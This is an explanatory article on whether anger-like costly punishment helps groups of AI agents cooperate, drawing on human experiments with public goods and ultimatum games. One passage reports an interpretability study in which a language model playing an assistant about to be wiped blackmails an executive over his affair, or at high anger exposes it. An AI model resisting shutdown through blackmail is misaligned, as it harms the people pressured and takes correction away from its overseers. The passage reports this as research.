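# Anger-like punishment and cooperation among AI agents

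## Social dilemmas, costly punishment and what an anger-like disposition is

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Examples include visitors leaving litter in a public park and software agents each running a little over their share of a computing budget. One remedy is costly punishment, in which a member gives up something of its own so that a selfish member loses more. People do this readily, often in anger and often with nothing to gain. Developers can build, prompt or train AI agents to react in much the same way. Researchers disagree about whether this would make a group of agents cooperate better, and much of the evidence comes from a few simple games that long predate AI agents.

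### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a version about trading caps. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, but each likes the other's colour better. Each can cooperate by handing over their cap or defect by keeping it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both hand over their caps, each ends with 2, and if both keep them, each ends with 1. If only one hands over a cap, that player ends with nothing and the other has two caps worth 3 in total. Whatever the other does, each player gets 1 more by keeping their cap, so two self-interested players end with 1 each when they could have had 2. Any payoffs ordered T > R > P > S give the same result, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P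 the payoff of mutual defection and S what a lone cooperator gets.

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish a defection by defecting in the next round. The basic game allows no other punishment. This may be enough between two players, but in a larger group, a member who stops cooperating to punish a defector also hurts the other cooperators.

In the ultimatum game, one player can punish the other directly. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed; if it rejects, both receive nothing. A responder who cares only about its own earnings accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this offers next to nothing. However, *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that people offer around 40 to 50% of the sum on average, and that acceptance falls quickly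 towards zero for offers below 20%. A responder who rejects 2 units out of 10 gives up 2 to make the proposer lose 8. A wish to increase the group's total earnings might explain why someone cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, but as Güth and Kocher point out, it cannot explain a rejection, which reduces that total to zero.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group of n players. Each player i starts with an endowment of e tokens and puts some number of them, cᵢ, into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides it equally among all players, whatever each of them put in. Player i's payoff is therefore

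πᵢ = e − cᵢ + (r/n)(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ), with 1 < r < n.

The condition on r creates the dilemma because each token in the pot returns more than one token to the group (r) but less than one to the player who contributed it (r/n). Self-interested players therefore contribute nothing. A free rider is a player who benefits from the others' contributions but contributes little or nothing.

*The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports that people typically contribute between 40 and 60% of their endowment in single-round games, but that contributions fall to rather low levels over ten anonymous rounds. It attributes the fall to many people matching others' contributions, though not quite in full, while some never contribute at all. Cooperation can decline this way even if nobody becomes more selfish. For example, someone who expects the others to give 80% gives perhaps 50%.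 After seeing 50%, the group expects the same again and gives about 30%.

### Fee, fine and who pays

Four players each have 20 tokens, which they can keep or contribute to a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and each player's share is 24. The three contributors end with 24 each, and the free rider ends with 44 because it also kept its original 20.

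Costly punishment adds a second stage, in which players see the contributions and can pay a fee to impose a fine on another player. A common choice is a fee of 1 token for a fine of 3. If each of the three contributors spends 4 tokens on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 36 and falls from 44 to 8, while each contributor falls from 24 to 20.

| Situation | Free rider | Contributor who punishes | Contributor who does not punish | Group total |
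|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | – | – | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | – | – | 80 |
| One free rider, no punishment | 44 | – | 24 | 116 |
| One free rider, all three others punish | 8 | 20 | – | 68 |
| One free rider, two others punish | 20 | 20 | 24 | 84 |

In this example, a player gains 12 tokens by free riding (44 instead of 32), so any fine above 12 makes free riding a bad choice. The contributors need to spend only 5 tokens between them to impose such a fine. If a player knows in advance that they will punish free riding, it contributes, and nobody spends anything on punishment. But once a free rider has kept its tokens, paying to punish it cannot bring them back. If the game ends there, a contributor who cares only about its own earnings will not pay, and a free rider who understands this expects no fine.

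In the bottom row of the table, a contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two keeps 24 while they drop to 20, and the free rider still ends up worse off than if it had contributed. Contributing to the group but leaving the cost of punishment to others is called second-order free riding. If all three contributors do this, nobody punishes and the free rider keeps its 44. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, built this problem into a public goods game for language models, with the same multiplier, fee and fine. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which agents may pay to punish defectors or leave that to others.

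People fall into second-order free riding less than one would expect. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) sorted participants by whether they would match other people's contributions or give nothing regardless, then had everyone play a single round of a public goods game. Among those who could punish and met somebody who had contributed less than they had, 57% of the habitual free riders paid to punish, against 44% of the habitual cooperators. Only 46 people were in that comparison, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that people who free ride on contributions also free ride on punishment. Because the game had only one round, they could not have been punishing to get a better result in the next one.

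### Anger, calculation and spite

An anger-like punishment disposition is a tendency to give up some of one's own payoff to harm an agent seen as unfair, triggered by the unfairness rather than by a calculation of later gain. The term refers only to behaviour, whether or not the agent feels anything. An experimenter can test for the disposition by checking whether the agent punishes unfair treatment but not fair treatment, pays for the punishment out of its own earnings, and still punishes when it cannot gain later because strangers play only once, with no record of what they did. An agent with this disposition may still punish less when the fee is high, as an angry person might.

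Human punishment fits the pattern fairly well. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, had 182 male volunteers play six rounds of the four-player game described above and told them that they would never meet the same player twice. Three quarters of them paid at least once to punish someone who had contributed less than they had. In the experiment by Weber and colleagues, self-reported anger rose with the size of another player's shortfall and was mostly absent towards players who had given at least as much. Participants who reported stronger anger spent more on punishment, but so did those who reported more contempt, envy, irritation or jealousy, so the study does not show that anger in particular was the cause.

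Punishment is calculated when the punisher does it to profit later, for example through deterrence. In the worked example, a contributor who spends 4 tokens to turn the free rider into a contributor earns 8 more in every following round. The same person can punish for both anger-like and calculated reasons. Fehr and Fischbacher had people play ten ultimatum games over 10 units, each with a new partner. When proposers could not see a responder's record, responders refused offers below about 3 units on average. When proposers could see it, responders could get better offers by building a reputation for toughness. The average threshold then rose to more than 4 units, and 82% of the responders raised theirs. The refusals without a visible record are the anger-like part, and the increase is the calculated part. An experiment that lets punishers build a reputation measures the two parts together.

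A disposition to punish can benefit an agent even though no single act of punishment does, if others know about the disposition and behave better as a result. Weber and colleagues mention models in which seemingly irrational dispositions emerge for this reason, as a solution to commitment problems. A developer might likewise give an agent an anger-like disposition after calculating that it will deter free riders. The disposition is still anger-like if the agent itself punishes without making that calculation.

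Inequity aversion can also look like anger. An inequity-averse agent loses utility when others earn more than it does or when it earns more than others. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to pay 1 to make a richer free rider lose 3, because that narrows the gap. If paying 1 makes the free rider lose only 1, the gap stays the same and the agent no longer has that reason to punish. Weber and colleagues used these two prices in a second study to distinguish between the motives.

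Spite means valuing another agent's loss for its own sake, at least under some conditions, and it can arise without any unfairness. The clearest behavioural warning sign is antisocial punishment, which falls on agents that contributed as much as the punisher or more. Pfattheicher and Keller distinguish reactive aggression, an angry and impulsive response to provocation, from proactive aggression, which is unprovoked and serves a further end such as status. They classify the punishment of free riders as reactive and antisocial punishment as largely proactive. This distinction is close to the one between anger and spite but not identical, since someone who hurts a cooperator to gain status doesn't value the cooperator's loss for its own sake. Their evidence that punishing free riders is reactive is also thin. Men with lower baseline levels of the hormone cortisol, which earlier studies had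 mostly linked to reactive aggression, punished free riders more, but the correlation was only −0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation.

### Three forms in an AI agent

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such agents learn in a shared environment. A language-model agent is a large language model that receives a situation as text and chooses actions in it, often over many rounds. For example, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave each model the rules of the game, its own record and anonymous data on the other players, and asked for a decision with a reason. They gave the models no hint of the goal or how they should behave. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) acknowledges the danger of treating such systems as people, but argues that it is increasingly meaningful to ascribe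 dispositions to them because their interactions have become so open-ended and human-like.

In a reinforcement-learning agent, the disposition can be a term in the reward function, the formula that turns events in the game into the number the agent learns to increase. A designer might add a term that falls when another agent takes an unfair share and recovers when that agent loses. The agent can then learn to spend tokens on punishment that never earns them back. It is still maximising reward, so "later gain" has to mean gain in the game's own payoffs. Otherwise, no trained agent could qualify.

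A punishment term in an agent's reward is not enough to give it an anger-like disposition. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) describes a training method for public goods games among neighbours. Each agent's reward is its game payoff plus a term that penalises defectors in proportion to their neighbours' contributions. No agent decides to punish or gives up payoff to do so. The paper presents the penalty as an external rule and contrasts it with methods that alter an agent's preferences. The penalty works like a tax on free riding, so any cooperation it produces is evidence about such taxes rather than about anger-like dispositions.

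A prompt can set a language-model agent's emotion by telling it "you are angry", or elicit one by asking the agent to report its emotional state. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used the second method in a game of third-party punishment, in which an observer unharmed by an unfair act can pay to punish it. They asked some agents to rate how pleasant and how intense their emotional state was, without suggesting an answer, and did not ask the others. The agents that had to report an emotion punished more. This is better evidence of a disposition than obedience to an instruction to be angry, though the question itself may lead a model to treat emotion as relevant.

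The remaining form is an internal representation that a language model has learned from human text. Representing a character's anger helps the model predict what that character will write next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, averaged the model's internal activity over those stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a direction in the model's activity for each emotion, which they could strengthen or weaken while the model ran.

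In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, the model played an assistant that an executive was about to wipe, and it could blackmail him over his affair. Adding a little anger made blackmail more frequent, but adding a lot made it less frequent, apparently because the model stopped planning and exposed the affair to the whole company, which threw away its leverage. Harm that defeats the agent's own purpose is very different from calculated punishment. However, the scenario had no fee or fine, and nobody had broken a norm of sharing, so the result is only suggestive about punishment in groups. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results do not imply any subjective experience of emotion. The forms of anger-like disposition probably overlap in language models, and a prompt about anger probably works partly by activating a representation of anger.

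### Where the positions part

There are three main views on whether such dispositions help a group of agents. The first is that anger makes punishment credible, because an agent known to punish even at a loss deters free riders who would ignore a calculating agent's threats. The second is that costly punishment leaves the group worse off, because the fees and fines exceed the gains from restored cooperation. The third is that groups can enforce cooperation without anger, through rules or institutions that impose penalties whether or not any member is disposed to punish.

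Whether punishment leaves the group better off depends first on whether free riders expect it. If they do, the threat deters them without anyone spending tokens. If they learn only by being punished, the three contributors in the worked example destroy 48 tokens, 12 in fees and 36 in fines. This leaves the group with 68 tokens, less than the 80 it would have had if nobody had cooperated. The outcome then depends heavily on how long the group stays together. A reformed free rider adds 12 tokens a round to the group's total, so the group needs four rounds of full cooperation to recover the loss, and more if the punished agent retaliates or punishers pick the wrong target.

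The other disagreement is over who should hold the power to punish. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes a public goods game in which one agent, the leader, observes contributions and uses a budget that refills every round to fine the others. Contributors don't pay for the punishment, so second-order free riding does not arise. But the leader is exempt from the fines, and the group depends on the leader's honesty.

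## The case that anger makes punishment credible and cooperation last

A calculating contributor's threat to punish free riders is weak, because once a free rider has kept its tokens, punishing it no longer benefits the contributor. Anger could give the contributor a reason to punish anyway.

Economists came to this idea through the study of threats. Thomas Schelling argued around 1960 that people can sometimes gain by limiting their own freedom, like a general who burns the bridges behind his army so that the enemy knows the army will not retreat. Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, applied this to emotions, arguing that they can back up a threat that a calculating person would abandon when the time came to carry it out. The best-known version of the argument is Frank's *Passions within Reason* (1988).

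### The stolen briefcase

In Frank's example, Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith wants. If Smith steals it and Jones presses charges, Jones gets the briefcase back and Smith spends 60 days in jail. But the day in court costs Jones $300 in lost earnings, leaving him $100 worse off than if he had let the theft go. Jones is also about to move to a distant city, so he lacks the usual reason for taking a stand, which is to deter the next thief. If Smith knows that Jones is purely calculating, he can safely steal the briefcase, because any threat by Jones to press charges would be empty.

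Suppose that theft makes Jones so angry that he would give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see Smith punished. If Smith knows this, he leaves the briefcase alone. Jones keeps it and goes to work as usual, so his temper costs him nothing, though it would have cost him $100 if Smith had misjudged him and stolen it.

Anger can push Jones to sue and still leave him a choice. Frank compares an emotion to a tax on not acting. A hungry person who doesn't eat stays hungry, and a wronged person who doesn't retaliate stays resentful. Jones will sue if the resentment is worse than losing $100. If the court case cost him a year's pay, he might well decide not to sue, and a thief who knew the price of lawyers could count on that.

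Frank argues that vengefulness benefits people when it keeps others from provoking them. He doesn't claim that it always helps. His first chapter begins with the Hatfields and the McCoys, two Appalachian families who killed one another for more than 35 years, although either could have ended the feud by leaving the latest killing unanswered.

### What a thief has to know

Jones's temper therefore deters Smith only if Smith knows about it before he steals. Frank credits earlier economists with seeing that an irrational disposition can be profitable, but says that none of them dealt with how other people detect it. He argues that emotions show in signs such as posture, breathing, vocal pitch and facial tension, which people control only partly. He describes an Irish setter at a political rally in Berkeley that wandered through an excitable crowd, picked out a young man who was sitting blank-faced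 under the influence of some drug, and urinated on his back. The man did nothing. He had been vulnerable because he looked unlikely to react, and reacting afterward would not have helped him.

But someone who only looks vengeful does even better than someone who is, because the faker never has to go to court. Frank compares fakers to the viceroy butterfly, whose wing markings resemble those of the foul-tasting monarch, so it escapes predators without having to produce the foul taste. If copying were perfect and effortless, fakers would multiply until predators had no reason to avoid butterflies with those markings. Frank expects an uneasy balance in which some people have the emotion, others successfully fake it, and everyone else works to tell them apart. He thinks anger is harder to fake than joy.

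Visibility is also central in evolutionary models. *Evolution and Negative Reciprocity* considers people who differ in how strongly they desire revenge. If others can't see the difference, less vengeful people are cheated just as often but lose less by taking revenge, so vengefulness shrinks towards zero over the generations. If others can see it, vengeful people are cheated less often and may do as well or better. In Friedman and Singh's (2008) model, evolution can settle on either a population of only non-vengeful types, in which nobody gains from cooperating, or a mix of vengeful and non-vengeful types, in which both gain. The benefits of anger can therefore outweigh the losses from revenge, but anger is not guaranteed to become established.

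*Emotions as strategic signals* objects to the game theory behind Frank's argument. According to the article, Frank has to rely on the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", the idea that a rational agent would adopt a policy of cooperating with others who have the same policy, even when it would gain more by defecting. Critics of Gauthier answer that an agent who prefers to defect when the moment comes will defect, and that an agent whose feelings make it prefer something else is playing a game with different payoffs. This is a good objection to calling anger rational, but it barely weakens the claim that anger deters. If a developer writes a taste for punishing into an agent's reward, a free rider that knows about the reward will still expect to be punished, however theorists describe the game.

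Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe a direct test of whether anger makes a threat believable. People played an online ultimatum game over one dollar. Before making an offer, the proposer saw a written demand from the responder and a short video of her face. When the responder demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference, presumably because proposers already believed that she would reject any lower offer. Anger helped only where the threat was in doubt, as the commitment argument predicts.

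But the responder was an actress sending a message the experimenters had prepared, so the proposers paid more in response to acted anger. A language-model agent could fake anger even more easily, since it loses nothing by writing a furious message. Other agents would have better reason to trust a record of fines it had paid to impose, or a reward function they could inspect.

### Why a threat can make itself true

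Frank's Jones gets angry whenever someone steals from him. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) uses a more specific theory, in which people get angry when things turn out worse than they expected. In one version of its game, player 1 can share, which gives her $7 and player 2 $13, or she can grab. If she grabs, player 2 can accept, which leaves her with $17 and him with $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. To punish, player 2 therefore pays a fee of $3 to impose a fine of $17 on player 1.

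Player 2's frustration, F, is the amount he expected to earn minus the most he can still earn, or zero if that difference is negative. His utility is

u₂ = π₂ − θ · F · π₁,

where π₁ and π₂ are the players' earnings in dollars and θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt player 1. If he expected her to share, he expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so F = 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − 170θ to him and punishing is worth 0, which means that he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he expected $3 and can still get it. F is then zero, and he takes the $3 however hot-tempered he is.

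So a person with the same temper punishes in one setting and yields in another. When people expect sharing, a grab makes them angry enough to punish it, which keeps people sharing, but when they expect grabbing, nobody gets angry and the grabbing continues. A threat can move the players from grabbing to sharing. If player 2 says he will punish a grab and expects player 1 to believe him, he starts to expect $13, so a grab would now make him angry enough to carry out the threat. On this account, anger protects cooperation that people already count on but does much less for a group resigned to free riding.

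Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the theory with 294 people who played 20 rounds against changing partners for varying amounts of money. In half of the sessions, player 2 could send a message first. Player 1 shared 58% of the time in those sessions and 41% in the others. In the simpler of their two games, player 2 punished 43% of grabs after sending a threat and 18% after sending some other message. A similar difference appeared when the researchers compared the same person's choices across rounds, so the gap does not arise just because hot-tempered people send more threats. But people may have sent threats in rounds when they already felt like punishing.

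The threat also weakened quickly as the fee for punishing rose. Without messages, players in the simpler game punished 65% of grabs when it cost them $1 but only 8% when it cost them $5, and sharing fell from 68% to 8%. The $5 fee imposed a $15 fine, the one-to-three ratio common in public goods experiments. The threats created little wealth, because sharing and an accepted grab both leave the pair with $20 in total, so a successful threat mostly moves money from one player to the other. The average pair gained $1.05 when messages were possible, but only because fewer rounds ended in punishment. Testing whether angry punishers can make a whole group richer or more cooperative requires a game in which cooperation creates wealth.

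### Contributions with and without punishment

The most influential experiment is reported in Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). They had 240 students play the four-player game from the worked example, with the same stakes and the same fee of 1 for a fine of 3. Each student played six rounds with punishment and six without, and the order varied between students. A player could spend up to 10 tokens on punishing each of the others. The students never met the same person twice and could not see what anyone had done in earlier rounds. Fehr and Gächter call the punishment altruistic because, if a fine reformed a free rider, only the free rider's later groups would benefit, and the punisher would not be in them.

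Even so, about 84% of the students punished at least once, and a third did so more than five times in six rounds. In roughly three quarters of cases, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less than average. In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens. In the last round without it, about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer, and most of those gave nothing.

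The timing of the change matters most for credibility. Contributions jumped in the first round that allowed punishment, before anyone had paid a fine, and dropped as soon as the option was removed. The students evidently expected strangers to give up money to punish them, and the strangers did so.

Two years earlier, Fehr and Gächter had compared groups that stayed together with groups that the computer reshuffled each round. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round, and the punisher's fee rose faster than the number of points. In lasting groups, contributions averaged 38% of the endowment without punishment and 85% with it. In reshuffled groups, they averaged 19% and 58%. People in lasting groups could also punish for calculated reasons, so anger cannot be credited with all of the 85%.

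Neither experiment settles whether the groups ended up with more money after the fees and fines. In many cultures, the option to punish does not raise contributions.

### Whether anger is the cause

To find out why students punished, Fehr and Gächter asked them to imagine that they had contributed 16 tokens, that two others had contributed 14 and 18, and that they then met the fourth member, who had contributed 2, by chance. On a scale from 1 to 7, 47% rated their anger at 6 or 7, and another 37% rated it at 5. When the other contributions in the story were much lower, and so closer to the free rider's, only 17% chose 6 or 7. When asked to imagine being the free rider, about three quarters expected the others' anger to reach 6 or 7, compared with the 47% who reported that much anger as contributors. The commitment argument depends on people expecting such anger. But the students were reacting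 to a story, and their answers do not show that the angriest students did the punishing.

Other experiments link anger more directly to punishment. Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) reported that anger explained rejections in the ultimatum game better than the judgement that an offer was unfair. Bosman and van Winden (2002) used a game in which one player decides what share of another's earnings to take, and the victim can destroy some of those earnings before the transfer. Destroying earnings was associated with irritation and contempt. In a modified trust game, Hopfensitz and Reuben (2009) found that anger drove punishment, and that the people punished tended to retaliate unless they felt guilt or shame. Anger may therefore sustain cooperation only when the punished agent has something like guilt or shame, and a developer who builds in anger alone may get retaliation instead.

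All of this evidence is correlational, and angry people may differ from calm ones in other ways. Noussair, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Emotions in Public Goods Games with and without Punishment*, describe an experiment by Drouvelis and Grosskopf that comes closer to testing cause. It put people into an angry or a happy mood before a single round of the public goods game. The angry people punished more, as the theory predicts, but they also contributed less. A group of agents that are angry from the start might therefore punish free riding more but also free ride more, which is a reason to make anger a response to particular unfair acts rather than an agent's general mood.

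Noussair and colleagues filmed people's faces during ten rounds of the game, in groups that stayed together, with a fee of 1 and a fine of 3. Ten times a second, software compared each face with the typical expressions of six emotions. When no punishment was possible, people looked angrier on learning that they had contributed more than the others. But when they could punish, the anger on their faces in the ten seconds before the decision did not predict how much they punished. A generally negative expression did, and sadness, fear and disgust accounted for it better than anger. Noussair and colleagues suggest that researchers in some earlier studies may have mistaken disgust for anger.

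This is a problem for the view that anger in particular makes people punish, but the study is weak evidence on its own. It was small, and the paper reports its size inconsistently, giving 92 participants but also 28 groups of four, which would require 112. The software's 90% accuracy rate comes from actors posing for the camera, and people about to fine someone over a computer may show little emotion on their faces. The working paper's abstract also concluded that monetary punishment seems to raise cooperation solely by making free riding less profitable. That conclusion is missing from the abstract of the published version, *The role of emotions in public goods games with and without punishment* (2024), which says only that monetary punishment relies less on emotions.

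The experiments are good evidence that people punish because of a negative emotional reaction to how others have treated them, and weaker evidence that the emotion is anger. For AI agents, what the emotion is called matters less than what triggers it, because the commitment argument requires an agent that reacts to past unfairness even when it gains nothing by reacting. The students who fined strangers they would never meet again reacted in this way.

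### Angry words instead of fines

If people punish to show how they feel, they may be able to do it without destroying any money. Xiao and Houser (2005) let some responders in an ultimatum game send the proposer a written message along with their decision. When offered a fifth of the money or less, 60% of responders who could not write rejected the offer, compared with 32% of those who could. For nearly half of the people who would otherwise have rejected these offers, telling the proposer off seems to have been enough.

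The same thing happens in public goods games. In an experiment summarised by Noussair and colleagues, Dickinson and Masclet made some players wait five minutes before punishing. A second group also waited, but could rate their feelings and write a message that nobody would read. A third group could do all this and also assign disapproval points that never reached their targets. The more outlets players had for their feelings, the less they spent on fines.

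Responders can express anger without destroying payoffs, but deterring unfair offers may require destroying them. A responder who sends an angry note and then takes the money is better off in the short term, but a proposer who expects nothing worse than a note has little reason to make a fair offer. Xiao and Houser's game ended after one decision, so it could not show whether offers would fall over time.

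In one version of the face-reading experiment, players could give each other disapproval points that cost nothing to give and took nothing from the recipient. Contributions were high at first but began to fall in the third round, even as players handed out more and more points. By the tenth round, members were contributing less than the 14 or 15 tokens given in groups with fines, but more than the roughly 3 given in groups without any punishment. Disapproval evidently works for a while, perhaps until people notice that it has no consequences. In an earlier experiment, Noussair and Tucker found that groups with both disapproval points and fines contributed more, and earned more, than groups with only one of the two. That suggests an angry agent could spend less on punishment by complaining first and imposing a fine only when complaints fail.

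### How punishers could survive among free riders

Strong reciprocity is the tendency of people to cooperate and to punish those who don't, even at a personal loss they won't recover. It is hard to explain how this tendency evolved, because second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish, do better than punishers in the same group. In a review of work by Fehr and his collaborators, Elster (2005) credits them with showing how punishment might overcome both this problem and the obstacles to selection between groups.

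Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson worked out how in a model published in 2003. Let x be the share of a group that contributes without punishing and y the share that contributes and punishes. Everyone else free rides. Up to a constant, the payoffs are

- contributor: b(x + y) − c
- free rider: b(x + y) − p·y
- punisher: b(x + y) − c − k(1 − x − y)

Let b be the benefit each member would get if everyone contributed, and c what a member gives up by contributing. A free rider would lose p if everyone punished it, and a punisher would lose k if everyone else were a free rider. If y is the fraction of the group who are punishers, free riding is worse than contributing when p·y is greater than c. For example, if c is 0.2 and p is 0.8, more than a quarter of the group must be punishers.

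The last term, k(1 − x − y), is the important one. It is how much less a punisher earns than a plain contributor, and it shrinks as free riders become rarer. If k is 0.2, the punisher earns 0.1 less when half the group free rides, but only 0.004 less when one member in fifty does. A contributor, by contrast, earns 0.2 less than an unpunished free rider however rare free riders become.

In the model, people tend to copy whoever earns more. Two groups sometimes come into conflict, and the one with more contributors tends to win and replace the other. When nobody punishes, copying spreads free riding within groups faster than conflict between groups can remove it, unless the groups are small. When punishers are common, they lose only a little by punishing an occasional lapse, and competition between groups is strong enough to outweigh that loss. Cooperation then lasts in much larger groups.

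Getting punishment started is harder, because a lone punisher among free riders loses the most from punishing and deters nobody. In 2010, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles addressed this with a model in which group members first signal whether they are willing to punish, and then punish only if enough others are willing too, so punishers don't act when they are too few to succeed.

The evolutionary explanation also depends on selection acting on groups, and with AI agents the developer largely decides whether it does. Punishers can survive if the developer runs many teams and copies the most productive one. Copying the agent with the highest individual score in each team will instead eliminate punishers, slowly if free riders are rare and quickly if they are not.

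### Whether it happens outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala made the best-known objection in 2012. He accepts that people in laboratories pay to punish free riders, but denies that this explains how cooperation survives in real communities. According to Guala, anthropologists who study small societies without police or courts seldom see individuals make serious sacrifices to punish a free rider on their own. Instead, they see gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which require little sacrifice, or penalties that the community organises so that no one person bears the burden. When an experiment lets people fine others and gives them hardly any other way to respond, they will naturally use the fines.

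Defenders of strong reciprocity reply that people rarely have to carry out a threat that works. If everyone expects free riders to be punished, there will be few free riders and little punishment for an anthropologist to record. This follows from the theory, and in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions jumped before anyone had paid a fine. But Guala answers that his opponents cannot count both frequent and rare punishment as evidence for their theory. He has a point. To tell an effective threat from an absent one, researchers have to remove the threat and see whether cooperation falls, which is easy in a laboratory but rarely possible in a village.

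Other defenders point to actual cases. Among the Turkana, East African herders with no central authority, a man who acts like a coward in combat can be beaten by men of his own age group, including men he did not harm. The Walbiri of Australia choose someone to carry out a punishment and others to protect that person from revenge. Punishment in these cases places real burdens on people who are often not the victims. But neither case looks much like an angry individual fining a stranger on the spot. The Turkana discuss whether the man has done wrong before anyone touches him, and a Walbiri punisher acts for the community and has guards.

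## The case that costly punishment wastes more than it saves

Most sceptics of costly punishment accept that, as Fehr and Gächter showed, strangers contribute more when they can fine one another. But they argue that contributions matter only because they make people better off, and that a group can contribute more and still end up poorer once its members have paid the fines and the cost of imposing them.

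### What a fine has to achieve

In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, every token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total. Every token spent on punishment removes 4, the fee of 1 plus the fine of 3. The group's total therefore changes by

(r − 1) × ΔC − (fee + fine) × P,

where r is the multiplier, ΔC is the rise in the group's contributions and P is the number of tokens its members spend on punishment. With these numbers, a token spent on punishment pays for itself only if it brings in almost 7 extra tokens of contributions, either at once or in later rounds.

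Suppose all four members contribute 10 tokens when nobody can punish. The group then has 104 tokens. Once punishment is possible, they each contribute 15, which would raise the total to 116, but they also spend 4 tokens fining one another. This removes 16 tokens and leaves 100. Contributions have risen by half, but the average member is 1 token worse off. If the members had spent 3 tokens on punishment, they would have broken even.

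An experimenter who reports only contributions would count this as a success.

### Winners who did not punish

*Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on the sceptics' side. In it, 104 students in Boston played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. Cooperating meant paying 1 unit so that the other player received 2, or in some sessions 3. Defecting meant taking 1 unit from the other player. In half of the sessions, players had a third option of paying 1 unit to make the other player lose 4.

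The option to punish made people more cooperative. Cooperation rose from 21% to 52% of all choices when it gave the other player 2 units, and from 43% to 60% when it gave 3 units. Yet average payoffs did not change significantly in either case, even though people chose to punish only 6 to 8% of the time.

In the sessions that allowed punishment, people who punished more earned less, and the five highest earners in one session never punished. They might have been lucky to meet cooperative partners, so Dreber and colleagues looked at how people responded to a defection. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish.

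The design made punishment less worthwhile than it looks, because a player who punished gave up the chance to cooperate or defect in that round. If the other player defected again, defecting in return left both with zero, whereas punishing left the punisher down 2 units and the other player down 3. Dreber and colleagues consider this trade-off a strength of their design, since people outside the laboratory also have alternatives to punishing. But defecting in return works well only between two players.

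The high earners may also have been second-order free riders who benefited from other players' fear of being fined, so punishers' low earnings don't show that punishment was useless to everyone else. The unchanged average payoff is better evidence for the sceptics, because it includes both those who paid for punishment and those who benefited from it.

Dreber and colleagues also reviewed earlier public goods experiments and found only one in which punishment had raised average payoffs. In most, it had either lowered them or made no significant difference. Hokkaido University's *Is punishment as effective as we think?* describes a later experiment in which players who could punish defected less but also earned significantly less than a comparison group. Defection fell partly because some players punished instead, which also hurt others.

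### Gains that take time

In 2008, Gächter, Renner and Sefton replied to the sceptics that these experiments had ended too soon for the gains from cooperation to make up for the early fines.

*Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment in which researchers put 207 people into groups of three that stayed together for either 10 or 50 rounds, and told them in advance how long the game would last. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and each token a player contributed returned half a token to every member of the group. In some groups, players could pay 1 token to make another player lose 3.

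In the ten-round games, the option to punish raised contributions by 3.6 tokens per player per round but lowered earnings by 4.7. In the fifty-round games, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3.

Each contributed token added half a token to the group's total in this game, so these figures put the value of the extra contributions at 1.8 tokens per player per round in the short games and 4.8 in the long ones. Fees and fines must therefore have used up about 6.5 tokens per player per round in the short games and 1.8 in the long ones. The long games did better mostly because people punished less, and partly because they contributed more.

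Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* quotes Gächter as saying that in the long run "punishment just works as a threat", as the commitment argument predicts. But Yong also reports that people in the long games contributed more and handed out smaller punishments even in the first ten rounds. They may have had less to be angry about, or they may have been taking the future into account. If the second is true, an agent that reacts to unfairness without considering how long the game will last might punish as heavily in a long game as people do in a short one.

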